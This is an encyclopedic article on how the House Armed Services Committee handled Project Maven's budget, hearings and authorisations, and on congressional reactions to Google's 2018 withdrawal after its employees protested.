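# The House Armed Services Committee and Project Maven after Google's 2018 withdrawal

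## Project Maven and the committee's powers before the protest, 2017 to March 2018

Project Maven is a United States Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning to military intelligence. The Pentagon began it in April 2017 to help analysts review drone video from the war against the Islamic State (ISIS), and later extended it to other kinds of data and to targeting. Google was an early contractor. Its involvement became public in March 2018, and its employees protested. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and the project continued without the company.

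The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon for the House of Representatives. With its Senate counterpart, it drafts the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, which approves programmes and recommends amounts for them. Other committees write the separate appropriations law that provides the money. Accounts of Maven's early funding often conflate the two laws.

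### The memo and the team

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created the programme on 26 April with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" so far and had to use artificial intelligence (AI) more effectively "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors".

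Work's remedy was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, which was meant to turn the department's enormous stock of data into usable intelligence quickly. Its first task was to field software that would automate, or at least speed up, the processing of full-motion video from small tactical and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against ISIS. Processing meant watching the footage, recording what was in it and passing on the findings. Work told the team to organise data labelling, to build, buy or adapt algorithms, and to find the computing power. It was then to fit the results, in 90-day sprints, into programs of record, which have an approved requirement and their own place in the long-term budget.

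Work put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge of oversight, and made that office's director for warfighter support, Air Force Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the team's director. A steering group included senior people from the Joint Staff, the armed services and the Pentagon's general counsel, among others. Work asked for monthly updates, with the first due within five days. He also directed the team to absorb existing algorithm projects across defence intelligence and, once the drone-video work succeeded, to extend the technology to other intelligence missions.

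Everyone in this chain worked for the executive branch. The closest link to Congress on the memo's long distribution list was the Pentagon's assistant secretary for legislative affairs. That is normal for an internal order, but it meant the committee had to exert its influence from outside, through the budget and the information it could demand.

The Project Maven team had six members at first, none of them an expert in AI or even computer science, according to Allen (2017), who described the project in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led the team. Outside specialists had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow, data-rich problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Drone video seemed to fit. Thousands of people already worked on it, yet a team of analysts on duty around the clock could analyze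 only a fraction of what one drone's sensors collected, and nobody ever looked at most of the rest.

### How the early software worked

Analysts and engineers first sorted and cleaned the footage, and a commercial data-labelling company provided services on the department's unclassified and classified networks so that the workforce could label images. Cukor described this work in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* and said the immediate focus was 38 classes of object that mattered in the fight against ISIS. *Algorithmic Warfare Cross Functional Team (AWCFT)* (2019), a budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, gives persons, vehicles and weapons as examples of what Maven's algorithms detect. Allen reported that by December 2017 people had labelled more than 150,000 images one by one, and that the team hoped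 to reach a million by the end of January. The team needed that many because the same truck looks different from another height or angle, at another resolution, or in a crowd of other objects.

The labelled images were then used to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, the network produces a guess for each image, the guess is compared with the human label, and the values are adjusted slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network can pick out the same classes of object in unlabelled footage. Training takes a great deal of computation on graphics processors. Allen judged the Pentagon's existing systems close to useless for this, so the team built its own computing clusters.

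Engineers next had to put the trained model into software that analysts already used. There it detected and classified objects in the video and raised an alert. An analyst then interpreted the result. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before.

The International Business Times UK reported Shanahan's acknowledgement that the first versions sometimes mischaracterised objects and that analysts' corrections improved the system's accuracy. The errors arose partly because models trained on one landscape were used in another, such as one with more scrub.

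Project Maven fielded its first algorithms quickly by Pentagon standards. In early December 2017, they went to intelligence analysts who were supporting real drone missions against ISIS. WTKR's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) dates the start of funding to June, about six months earlier. US Special Operations Command and its subordinate commands had important roles in the effort, according to the Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reports that the software had reached 10 sites by April 2018 and that the team planned to reach 30 by the middle of the year.

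How close this work was to the use of force was already open to dispute. Cukor had said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", which seems a fair description of the software. The Congressional Research Service, however, described the same tools as meant to "automatically identify hostile activity for targeting". Allen, who admired the project, thought the stakes were low while a machine was only counting cars, but added that drone surveillance can also help establish whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore open to attack. These accounts are compatible, because the software found objects and a human then made the decision, which could be to strike.

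### What the committee can do to a programme

Bill text is the committee's strongest instrument. Once passed by both chambers and signed by the president, a provision can set up an office, forbid a use of money or require a report by a given date. The bill also has funding tables, which list an authorised amount for each line-item request in the defence budget.

The committee also sends the House a report with the bill, in which it explains its decisions and gives the Pentagon instructions too detailed for the statute. Its report on the fiscal 2017 bill lists "items of special interest" under the various accounts, including one on brigade combat teams' use of drones in training.

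The appropriators' reports take much the same form, and the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2018* (2017) shows how detailed the committee's control can be. In one table, the committee cut $1.7 million from the $8.7 million that the Army wanted for a small loitering munition, citing "insufficient budget justification". It also directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief to deliver a briefing on advanced materials by 30 April 2018, but only encouraged the defense secretary to give one on a long-range strike weapon. Officials pay close attention to this difference in wording. Report language is not itself law, but Congress can call for compliance with it. In the explanatory statement for Congress' *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2018* (2018), negotiators wrote that the House report's language "warrants full compliance" unless they had said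 otherwise.

The committee also has a say when the Pentagon wants to move money after the budget has passed. The Department of Defense's *June 2018 Prior Approval Request (Omnibus)* (2018) lists the moves that need approval first: those that use a transfer authority, exceed a set threshold, affect an item of special congressional interest or start something new. The Pentagon seeks consent from four "congressional defense committees", including the House Armed Services Committee. *Pentagon’s Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018) is therefore wrong to state that only the appropriations committee has to agree. *Summary of Drone Spending in the FY 2019 Defense Budget Request* (Gettinger, 2018) reports that the Air Force asked in September 2017 to shift funds towards small Puma drones for guarding bases, and that the request failed after the Senate Armed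 Services Committee did not respond. Silence from the House committee can have the same effect.

Hearings and briefings are not binding, but they put officials on the record and show the Pentagon what members care about. The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities did most of this work on Maven. (After later reorganisations, its successor in this field is the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation.) At a hearing in January 2018, the subcommittee's chair, Elise Stefanik, called for a "national level effort" to preserve the country's technological edge in AI. The chairman of the full committee, Mac Thornberry, was more cautious. The Congressional Research Service quoted him as saying that "we're always a lot better at developing technologies" than at making policies for their use. Neither statement was about Maven in particular, but they suggest that the committee's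 leaders wanted more military AI and knew that the rules were lagging behind.

All of these powers depend on members being able to find the programme, which was not easy in 2017. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Pentagon had no separate budget line for AI and spread the money across lines with general titles. It suggested that Congress might create a separate AI line to make the spending visible.

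### Maven's first money

Maven's first funds came from a budget line for miscellaneous support to the under secretary for intelligence, which also paid for a personnel appraisal system. The Pentagon asked for an extra $8.5 million for fiscal 2017 and an increase of $30 million for fiscal 2018 in *General Support to OUSD(I)* (2017), a May 2017 budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Both requests were "primarily" to set up the new team, and the money was for algorithm development, data-labelling interfaces and graphics processors. The project within the line that received the money had been running on about $350,000 a year, and the Pentagon forecast that its budget would return to $350,000 in 2019.

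Congress funded the first request within two months of the team's creation, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The early start probably mattered more than the size of the sum, because Maven was already under way when fiscal 2018 began in October 2017 without a full appropriations law. Until March, the Pentagon operated under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that hold spending at the previous year's level and generally bar new projects.

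The fiscal 2018 NDAA, which became law in December 2017, set policy and authorised amounts, but the Pentagon could not spend money until Congress appropriated it. The full-year money came in March 2018, when Congress passed an omnibus appropriations law. *Omnibus hands $100M increase to Pentagon's artificial-intelligence 'pathfinder'* (Doubleday, 2018) reported that the law provided $131 million for Maven, when the Pentagon had sought $31 million. The $31 million was the request for the whole support line, and Maven's share was at most about $30 million, but the increase was still roughly $100 million. It came from the appropriators and should not be credited to the House Armed Services Committee.

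Several other figures for the same period are in circulation, and they do not measure the same thing.

| Amount | Fiscal year | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 million | 2017 | Extra money requested, mainly for Maven | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| $30 million | 2018 | Increase requested, mainly for Maven | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| $131 million | 2018 | Appropriation, in the support line | Doubleday |
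| $60 million | 2018 | Maven funding under a different budget line | Gettinger |
| $16 million | 2018 | Amount "allocated" in the NDAA, line not identified | Cassano |
| About $70 million | Not stated | The project's "price tag", without a breakdown | Allen |

Maven's initial funding is most often given as $70 million. Allen published that figure three months before the 2018 appropriation became law, so it cannot be the amount appropriated. It is also nearly twice the $38.5 million that the Pentagon requested in May 2017 for 2017 and 2018 together. Gettinger, working from the Pentagon's budget requests, placed $60 million for Maven in a line called Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation. The original request for that line, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation* (2017), was only $19 million and did not mention Maven, so the $60 million presumably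 reflects a later change. Gettinger warned that amended submissions and transfers can alter such figures. Adding the $8.5 million from 2017 to Gettinger's figure gives $68.5 million, or "about $70 million". Neither Allen nor Gettinger does this sum, and the match could be chance, but it would mean that Allen's figure was a two-year plan.

It is less clear what the $16 million covered. Cassano wrote that Maven had been in a line "focused on rapid prototyping", which does not describe the support line, and the amount matches neither of the two requests from May 2017. He also reported a rise of 580% to the following year's $93.1 million, but that amount is 5.8 times the $16 million, a rise of about 480%. If the $16 million covered all of Maven, the armed services committees had authorised roughly half of what the Pentagon asked for. It seems more likely that it covered one piece of the programme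 in one line, in which case it is not evidence of the committees' attitude. The figure is too weak to support a claim that the House committee tried to hold Maven back.

People disagreed about whether the programme needed so much more money. The Congressional Research Service noted that Shanahan had named funding as a barrier to further progress. Critics of bigger budgets replied that the military should make more use of research that companies were already paying for. Maven's experience supported both arguments, since it bought commercial technology but still had to pay for labelling, computing and integration. Congress sided with Shanahan before Google's employees made their objections public in April.

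## Google's exit and the response in Congress, April 2018 to 2019

### The employees' letter and Google's decision

Google's employees took their objections to chief executive Sundar Pichai, not Congress. By 4 April 2018, more than 3,100 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter against the Maven contract, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). In late June, Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan* put the number above 4,000.

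Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* printed the letter in full. The signers wanted Google to cancel the project immediately and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this ruled out only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it for such tasks. They argued that Google could not pass moral responsibility for its technology to a third party. In their view, Microsoft's and Amazon's participation did not help Google's case, because Google depended on the trust of billions of users. They also argued that the work would damage Google's brand and make it harder to recruit.

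More than 700 academics supported the employees in a separate letter. In extracts on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre site, they warned that tools like Maven's could become the basis for autonomous weapons, and that the military might one day combine its surveillance data with Google's data on ordinary people.

The employees' strongest point was about control after delivery. Google had said publicly that its technology was for "non-offensive uses only", but a supplier can hardly guarantee that the military will keep to such uses once it has the software.

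The size of the contract was also in dispute. Google had won it in September 2017 and worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement The Intercept described as an attempt at concealment. Executives told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but Gizmodo put its initial value at $15 million or more. The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, nearly twice what Congress had just appropriated for Maven for fiscal 2018.

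Nearly a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Greene told the cloud division that Google would not seek another contract. According to The Washington Times (2018), she said the existing contract had always been for 18 months and would end in March 2019, with "no follow-on".

This gave the employees less than they had asked for. Google kept working on Maven for another nine months and did not give up military contracts in general. Pichai did announce that the company would not develop AI for weapons, a pledge that CNAS's *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet* (2018) mocked as grandiose. When the contract was about to end, The Intercept obtained an email from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud computing service. He added that Google was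 still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. (By 2026 the company had a new Pentagon AI contract, as Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported.)

### Robert Work's reply

Robert Work, who had created Maven as deputy secretary of defense, answered the employees at a conference on 26 June. He had left the Pentagon the previous July and recently joined the advisory board of a big-data company. According to Bloomberg, he conceded that the software "might wind up with us taking a shot" but said that "it could easily save lives".

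Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) gives a fuller account of Work's criticism. Work asked what the employees would say if the project saved 500 American lives, or 500 allied ones. He accused them of creating a "moral hazard", in which one party takes a risk and another bears the consequences. He meant that the engineers could avoid work they found objectionable while soldiers faced more danger. He also said that Maven "was supposed to be the least objectionable" AI task the Pentagon could find.

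Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical, and he gave no example of a life that Maven had saved. Other speakers at the conference questioned whether lives saved was the right measure. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that it could hide the technology's less direct effects. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which later took over much of Maven, asked, "how many lives do you save if you avoid an action?"

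Work also didn't address the employees' main worry, since they had never denied that the software might be useful to soldiers. Josh Marcuse, staff director of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, came closer to addressing it. He argued that the Pentagon needed the companies' help to use AI prudently. If he was right, engineers who feared misuse had a reason to stay involved, though they would still have had to trust the Pentagon to listen to them.

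Work also objected to the AI research centre that Google had opened in China in 2017, saying that the Chinese military would use anything developed there. Several members of Congress shared this complaint.

### The April hearing and the June roundtable

The House Armed Services Committee had its first good opportunity to discuss the protest at a hearing on Pentagon innovation on 17 April, less than two weeks after the letter became public. One of the two witnesses was Eric Schmidt, a former chairman and chief executive of Google who was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet. Mac Thornberry, the committee's chairman, told members that Schmidt was there only as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board.

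Elise Stefanik was the only member to bring up Maven. In the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), she began with China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, then said that some technology companies "have expressed a reluctance to work with DOD". She acknowledged that Schmidt was not representing Google, mentioned news reports of the workforce's concerns about Maven, and asked, "How do we overcome this skepticism?"

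Schmidt replied that he had been "deliberately kept out of the particulars here" because of his two roles, and that he could not answer any questions about Maven. He guessed that the industry would eventually agree on principles for the proper use of AI, and that the Pentagon would then have to work with them or against them. Meyer (2018) had reported four days earlier, in *Google Is Reportedly Drafting ‘Ethical Principles’ After Employee Fury*, that Google was already drafting its own principles. Stefanik's time ran out after Schmidt's answer, and no other member followed up.

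She treated the employees' doubts as an obstacle to overcome in her question, but she did not criticise the employees and called the private-sector workforce "critically important". Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, said the companies' attitude mattered because they were driving AI and might not want government money, whereas the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space programme.

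Thornberry returned to the subject at the end of the hearing, when he asked Schmidt whether the IT industry was reluctant to do business with the Pentagon. He introduced the question by describing the difficulties of small firms, and Schmidt's answer was also about small firms. He described "a general fear that the overhead costs will kill the startup". This explanation did not fit Google, a large company whose engineers had not complained about paperwork. The committee's summary of the hearing, in an activity report from the U.S. Congress (2019), does not mention Google or Maven.

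In June, within weeks of Google's announcement, Stefanik's subcommittee held a closed roundtable on commercial AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Subcommittee, Tech Industry Meet to Discuss Artificial Intelligence* names Accenture, FireEye, Boston Consulting Group and Pilot.ai among the participants. The list is incomplete, so Google may still have attended, although it is not named. C4ISRNET (2018) linked the meeting to Stefanik's proposal for a national commission on AI, which was by then in the fiscal 2019 defence bill.

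Stefanik said afterwards, in remarks that FedScoop published, that the Pentagon's pilot programmes had made progress, "but now we must scale to success". James Langevin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, later recalled using the roundtable to express "serious concerns" about the Pentagon's "disjointed, ad hoc approach" to AI. Neither is on record as having discussed Google there.

### The Huawei letter

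The sharpest response from Congress was a letter to Pichai on 20 June about Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2018). Senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio signed it with Representatives Mike Conaway and Liz Cheney, both Republicans, and Dutch Ruppersberger, a Democrat.

Most of the letter was about Huawei's ties to the Chinese government. The signers cited a 2012 House intelligence committee investigation and a warning from the heads of six US intelligence agencies, among other evidence, and urged Google to reconsider its "strategic partnership" with the company. On Maven, they regretted that Google had ended its work with the Pentagon, and were "even more disappointed" that it seemed "more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the U.S. military". They asked Pichai to explain why Google would work with Huawei but not with the US military.

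Conaway and Cheney both sat on the House Armed Services Committee, and Cheney was vice chair of Stefanik's subcommittee. But they were only two of the committee's 62 members that spring, and they were writing for themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers* identified the other signers by their posts on different panels, including Senate Intelligence and House Appropriations. The signers were linked more by their criticism of China than by a role in overseeing Maven.

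The letter's inference that Google preferred the Chinese Communist Party to the US military was weak. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers question Google-Huawei partnership* pointed out that the signers had not identified a specific deal. The deal Google had announced that year was to put its Android Messages app on Huawei phones. According to NewsBusters' *Lawmakers Pressure Google to End Partnership with Chinese Company*, a Google spokeswoman told Reuters that the company had agreements with dozens of phone makers and gave none of them special access to user data. Google's decision to distribute a consumer app through a large manufacturer was independent of its decision not to renew custom military work after a staff revolt.

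Members could reasonably ask whether Google held its Chinese partners to the same ethical standards as the Pentagon, and this narrower criticism is harder to dismiss. Google's relationship with Huawei also went beyond a messaging app. In August 2019, Cotton and Rubio joined Senator Josh Hawley in asking about reports of a project with Huawei on listening devices for the home, which Google had reportedly suspended after the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist. Hawley's office published their questions in *Senators Hawley, Cotton, and Rubio Demand Answers on Google’s Relationship with Huawei* (2019).

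The 2018 letter also supported the employees' claim that Maven's software could help the military choose what to hit. Its signers described Maven as a project to "improve the accuracy of U.S. military targeting" and so reduce civilian casualties, whereas Google's executives had played down any connection with weapons. The employees and their critics in Congress disagreed about whether Google should build the software.

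### Accusations about China and loyalty

Other members went further. Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, which did not oversee the Pentagon, called the exit "un-American". General James Holmes, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, wanted the companies' help but was much milder. He said that dissent "is part of being an American", according to Axios' *What we're reading*, but he worried that Google's example would discourage other companies.

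Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, asked whether China had used disinformation or "influence operations" to bring about Google's decision. When a questioner asked for evidence, he said only that the government should be looking into these questions, MeriTalk reported. Thousands of Google employees had already signed a detailed explanation of their motives, and Hurd offered no reason to doubt it.

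Hawley raised the accusation about China in the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 March 2019, in the last month of Google's contract. He asked the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan (not the general of the same surname who directed Maven), whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon while doing work in China that benefited the Chinese government. Shanahan replied, "I haven't heard the word refuse," but said he saw "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs".

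General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. He then spoke about "industry partners" in general and called the effect "more of a direct benefit". Senator Josh Hawley's office titled its transcript *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019), which applies the stronger phrase to Google alone. Dunford's answer was loosely worded and can be read that way. In the published exchange, he did not name a project or technology that had reached the Chinese military, and nobody mentioned Maven.

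Dunford and President Donald Trump later met Pichai to discuss the concern raised in the exchange, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. In 2020, after the contract had ended, Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, confronted Pichai about Maven and China at a hearing of the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust panel, which Fox News covered in *Rep. Gaetz questions Google about anti-cop business decisions*.

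### The December hearing

The Armed Services subcommittee that dealt with Maven was much less interested in Google. On 11 December 2018, it held a hearing on AI with Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, and Lisa Porter, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering. The transcript, *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications* (House Armed Services Committee, 2019), does not contain the word "Google".

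Deasy mentioned Maven twice, and no member mentioned it. He called it the department's "AI pathfinder" and said that the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was reusing its tools and lessons to help with hurricanes and wildfires. When Ralph Abraham, a Louisiana Republican, asked who owned the algorithms that commercial companies built for the Pentagon, Deasy said that in projects such as Maven the companies would own some of them. Abraham wanted ownership rules set before development began. Nobody asked which parts of Google's work the Pentagon would keep when the contract ended three months later.

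Stefanik was mainly concerned about whether the United States was falling behind China. Porter said it was still ahead but in danger of losing its lead. Langevin pressed Deasy on how the Pentagon would secure ownership of its data, and complained that the first answer had not addressed his question. Jody Hice, a Georgia Republican, asked about Chinese espionage and then about recruiting data scientists. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, asked whether $2 billion over five years was enough for the Pentagon's advanced research agency to spend on AI.

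Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, came closest to raising companies' willingness to work with the Pentagon. He said private firms were producing technology faster than the military could install it, and asked whether the rules for buying it needed to change. Schmidt had given the same diagnosis in April, blaming the Pentagon's procedures.

The members also discussed the Pentagon's plans for cloud computing without mentioning that Google had dropped out of the competition for its $10 billion cloud contract two months before (Detrick, 2018). Lack of time may explain some of these omissions, since the hearing lasted an hour and votes on the House floor cut short the second round of questions. Even so, members had chosen to spend their time on the Pentagon's data, staff and procurement, over which they had some power, rather than on Google, which they could not force to renew a contract.

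Thornberry, Langevin and Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, appear to have made no public statement on Google's exit, and the committee took no formal position on it. Thornberry attended the December hearing but asked no questions. Smith was absent in April, when Susan Davis of California took his place. The April and December transcripts do not mention the exit, but members could have raised it on other occasions, including a classified session straight after the April hearing and a public session on 21 June about the transfer of military technology to rivals.

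No member of Congress appears to have publicly taken the employees' side either. Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the committee who represented part of Silicon Valley, was an obvious person to do so, but his questions to Schmidt in April were about privacy and how little Congress understood technology.

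## What Congress authorised, fiscal years 2019 to 2022

### The order of events in 2018

The House took its position on Maven's fiscal 2019 budget before Google announced its withdrawal on 1 June 2018. The Armed Services Committee filed its report on the defence bill on 15 May. Members were still considering amendments on the morning of 24 May, according to the Congressional Record (2018), and passed the bill later that day by 351 votes to 66.

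After Google's exit, the Senate passed its version on 18 June. Negotiators filed a conference agreement on 23 July and a revised one two days later (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The House approved the revised text on 26 July and the Senate on 1 August. President Trump signed it on 13 August.

The House therefore cannot have backed Maven in May to make up for the loss of Google or to rebuke the company. It did know about the protest, since the employees' letter had been public for almost six weeks when the committee filed its report, and Stefanik had asked Schmidt about it in April. The dates show only that the protest did not deter the committee.

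The conference negotiators had a better opportunity to react to Google's exit, but they did not cut Maven's funding. Cassano reported that Congress gave the Pentagon the full $93.1 million it had requested for the project, "despite recent controversy". The final votes are weak evidence of members' views on Maven. Members knew by July that Google was leaving, but they were voting on a $717 billion bill in which Maven accounted for about one dollar in every 7,700.

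Congress only agreed to what the Pentagon wanted for Maven, so other parts of the Act are better evidence of its enthusiasm for military AI. Cassano found $15 million for AI research that the Pentagon had not requested, with $10 million for the Air Force and $5 million for the Army.

### What the committee wrote in May

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), the House Armed Services Committee's report on the bill, mentions Project Maven in an item on the Navy's unmanned vessels. The committee noted that these vessels were producing a growing amount of imagery and sensor data that had to be processed. It recommended that the Navy coordinate with the under secretary of defense for intelligence and make sure that its needs for computer vision and AI "are incorporated into Project Maven" and other research programmes. It also supported the Pentagon's use of commercial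 technology.

This was a mild endorsement. The committee wanted Maven to serve more of the military, but it only "recommend[ed]" the step, without setting a deadline or asking for a briefing. In many neighbouring items, it directed officials to report back by a specific date.

The funding table lists Project Maven's money under Intelligence Capabilities and Innovation Investments, not under the project's name. The Pentagon requested $109.5 million for that line, up from $19 million in its original request a year earlier. The committee approved the full amount.

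Maven's budget line is one of a group of 37. The committee left it unchanged and altered only one of the others, cutting $10 million from a missile defence organisation because of "unjustified program growth". Members were evidently willing to object when a budget grew too quickly, but they did not object to the growth in Maven's line.

The committee was much harder on some other software projects. It recommended cutting $26.5 million from the Air Force's $106.1 million request for its air operations centres, after an earlier attempt to modernise their software had failed. It also wanted to withhold three-quarters of the remaining money until the Air Force explained how it estimated software costs. For the Pentagon's big cloud computing contract, it proposed blocking certain funds until the defense secretary submitted a report. It attached no comparable condition to Maven's budget line.

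One item touched on the employees' concerns without mentioning them or Maven. The committee told the defense secretary to assess, by 1 April 2019, what would happen if autonomous weapons, including those that used AI, spread internationally. The assessment had to cover the consequences of an arms race and explain how "appropriate human judgement", the Pentagon's standard for the use of such weapons, differed from "meaningful human control", the phrase that many campaigners for a ban prefer. The committee also wanted a strategy for influencing other countries' policies. Members treated these as questions of general policy and did not make Maven's funding depend on the answers.

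### Maven's budget from 2019 to 2022

The table gives the main amounts requested and authorised, not those appropriated, in millions of dollars. A dash means there is no confirmed figure for Maven.

| Fiscal year | Pentagon request | House | Conference agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 93.1 | Full request approved for the wider line (109.5) | 93.1 |
| 2020 | 221.2 for research; 250.3 in all | – | – |
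| 2021 | 250.1 | 200.1 | 250.1 |
| 2022 | 252.2 (forecast from the 2021 budget) | – | – |

Cassano mistakenly gave the 2019 increase as 580%, and Edwards (2018) soon repeated the figure in *DoD’s Machine Learning Project Gets 580% Funding Hike in FY 2019 NDAA*. The increase from $16 million to $93.1 million was $77.1 million, or 482%.

Even the corrected percentage is doubtful, because the $16 million probably covered only part of the programme. If Maven had $60 million in 2018, as Gettinger estimated, its budget rose by 55%. If it had the $131 million that Doubleday reported from the 2018 appropriations law, its budget fell by 29%. The 2019 authorisation shows that Congress was willing to fund Maven, but it is poor evidence of a surge in support.

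The fiscal 2020 budget was the Pentagon's first after Google's announcement. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), published that February, gave Maven its own budget line and requested $221.2 million for research and development, $20.8 million for operations and $8.2 million for procurement, for a total of $250.3 million. The $221 million sometimes given as Maven's funding for 2020 matches the research request, so it does not by itself prove what Congress provided.

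Officials attributed the increase to "critical AI architecture" that would help the Pentagon use AI for more than analysing imagery, and not to Google's departure. The cost of replacing Google could explain only a small part of the increase. The contract's initial value was estimated at about $9 million to $15 million, while the research request for 2020 was $128 million above the 2019 authorisation.

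By then Maven covered much more than video from small and medium-altitude drones. The Pentagon planned to use it on footage from high-altitude aircraft and from cameras that watch wide areas. It also planned to analyse captured enemy material, sound recordings, data from infrared satellites and publicly available information. As the algorithms improved, it expected to move them onto the aircraft, so that some of the analysis would happen on board.

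The 2020 request was also fairly open about Maven's connection to the use of force. Officials listed "Automatic Target Recognition" among the project's aims and wrote that a consolidated intelligence picture would "increase the lethality" of military operations by helping commanders decide faster. Google's employees had feared uses like these. The request did not describe a weapon that chose its own targets, but members who read it had little reason to think Maven was only meant to save analysts' time.

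The Pentagon requested $250.1 million for Maven in fiscal 2021, 13% more than the $221.2 million for research in 2020. The increase was mostly a change in accounting. Maven joined a pilot scheme that let selected software programmes pay for development, procurement and upkeep from one budget line. The 2021 request was about $0.2 million lower than the whole 2020 request for Maven.

In February 2019, the Pentagon expected Maven's research budget to drop to $45.3 million in 2021 and stay near that level until 2024, plus $5 million a year for operations. The actual request for 2021 was about five times the planned total. In the next budget, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDTE Vol3 OSD RDTE PB21 Justification Book*, officials forecast $252.2 million for 2022, followed by a drop to $120.2 million in 2023 and small increases after that. The decline would now come two years later and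 be less steep.

The Pentagon could plan to spend less on Maven without losing interest in it, because some of the cost would move to other budgets if the armed services took its algorithms into their own programs of record, as intended. The repeated forecasts suggest that officials regarded the peak as temporary, and that the handover was taking longer or costing more than they had expected. The $252.2 million for 2022 is one of these forecasts, not an amount that Congress authorised.

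### The House's proposed cut

In the fiscal 2021 bill, the House recommended $200.1 million for Maven, which was $50 million, or one-fifth, less than the Pentagon had requested. The cut does not look like a partisan attack on the programme. Democrats had won control of the House in the 2018 elections, and Adam Smith had replaced Thornberry as the committee's chairman, but the committee approved the bill by 56 votes to none in July 2020.

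The House wanted to slow Maven's spending without ending the programme. Its cut would have taken Maven below even the research part of the previous year's request, although the Pentagon wanted to keep spending level. But the remaining $200.1 million was still more than twice the 2019 authorisation and about four times what the Pentagon had planned for 2021.

The negotiators restored the $50 million in the conference agreement, which became law on 1 January 2021 when Congress overrode Trump's veto. Maven therefore received its full authorisation despite the House's recommendation. The disagreement, which the final law does not show, is the clearest case in these years of the House trying to give Maven less than the Pentagon requested.

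### An official, a strategy and a commission

In section 238 of the fiscal 2019 Act, Congress also required the defense secretary to name, within a year, a senior official with the main responsibility for coordinating the department's AI work. The official had to write a detailed strategic plan for developing AI and putting it into operational use. The section covered AI across the department, not Maven in particular.

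The House committee's bill, proposed in May, would have made the under secretary for research and engineering set up a council to oversee policy on AI and machine learning. The final law kept much of the council's purpose but made one official responsible and required that official to bring together people from across the department regularly. Congress could more easily question one official than a council when the work went badly.

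The official also had to help develop ethical and legal policies for the use of AI in military operations. This was one of the closest things in the Act to a response to the Google employees, who had wanted limits on what the technology could do. However, Congress set no limits itself and left the Pentagon to make the rules for its own systems.

The Pentagon gave the new role to the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, its central AI office. It had asked in June 2018 to move $70 million to start the centre, which Cassano reported could cost up to $1.75 billion over seven years. The first director, Jack Shanahan, brought experience from Maven to the wider effort.

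Section 1051 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body with 15 members and a budget of up to $10 million. Its job was to advise on how the United States could develop AI for national security and to consider the risks and ethical questions. The defense secretary chose two members and the commerce secretary chose one. The leaders of six congressional committees chose the other 12, including one each chosen by the chairman and senior Democrat of House Armed Services.

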